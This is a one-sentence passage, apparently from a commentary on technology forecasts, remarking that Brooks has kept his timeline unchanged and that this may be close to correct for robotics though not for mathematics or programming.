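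Brooks has not changed his timeline, which would be a sign of stubbornness in someone forecasting mathematics or programming but may be close to correct for robots.
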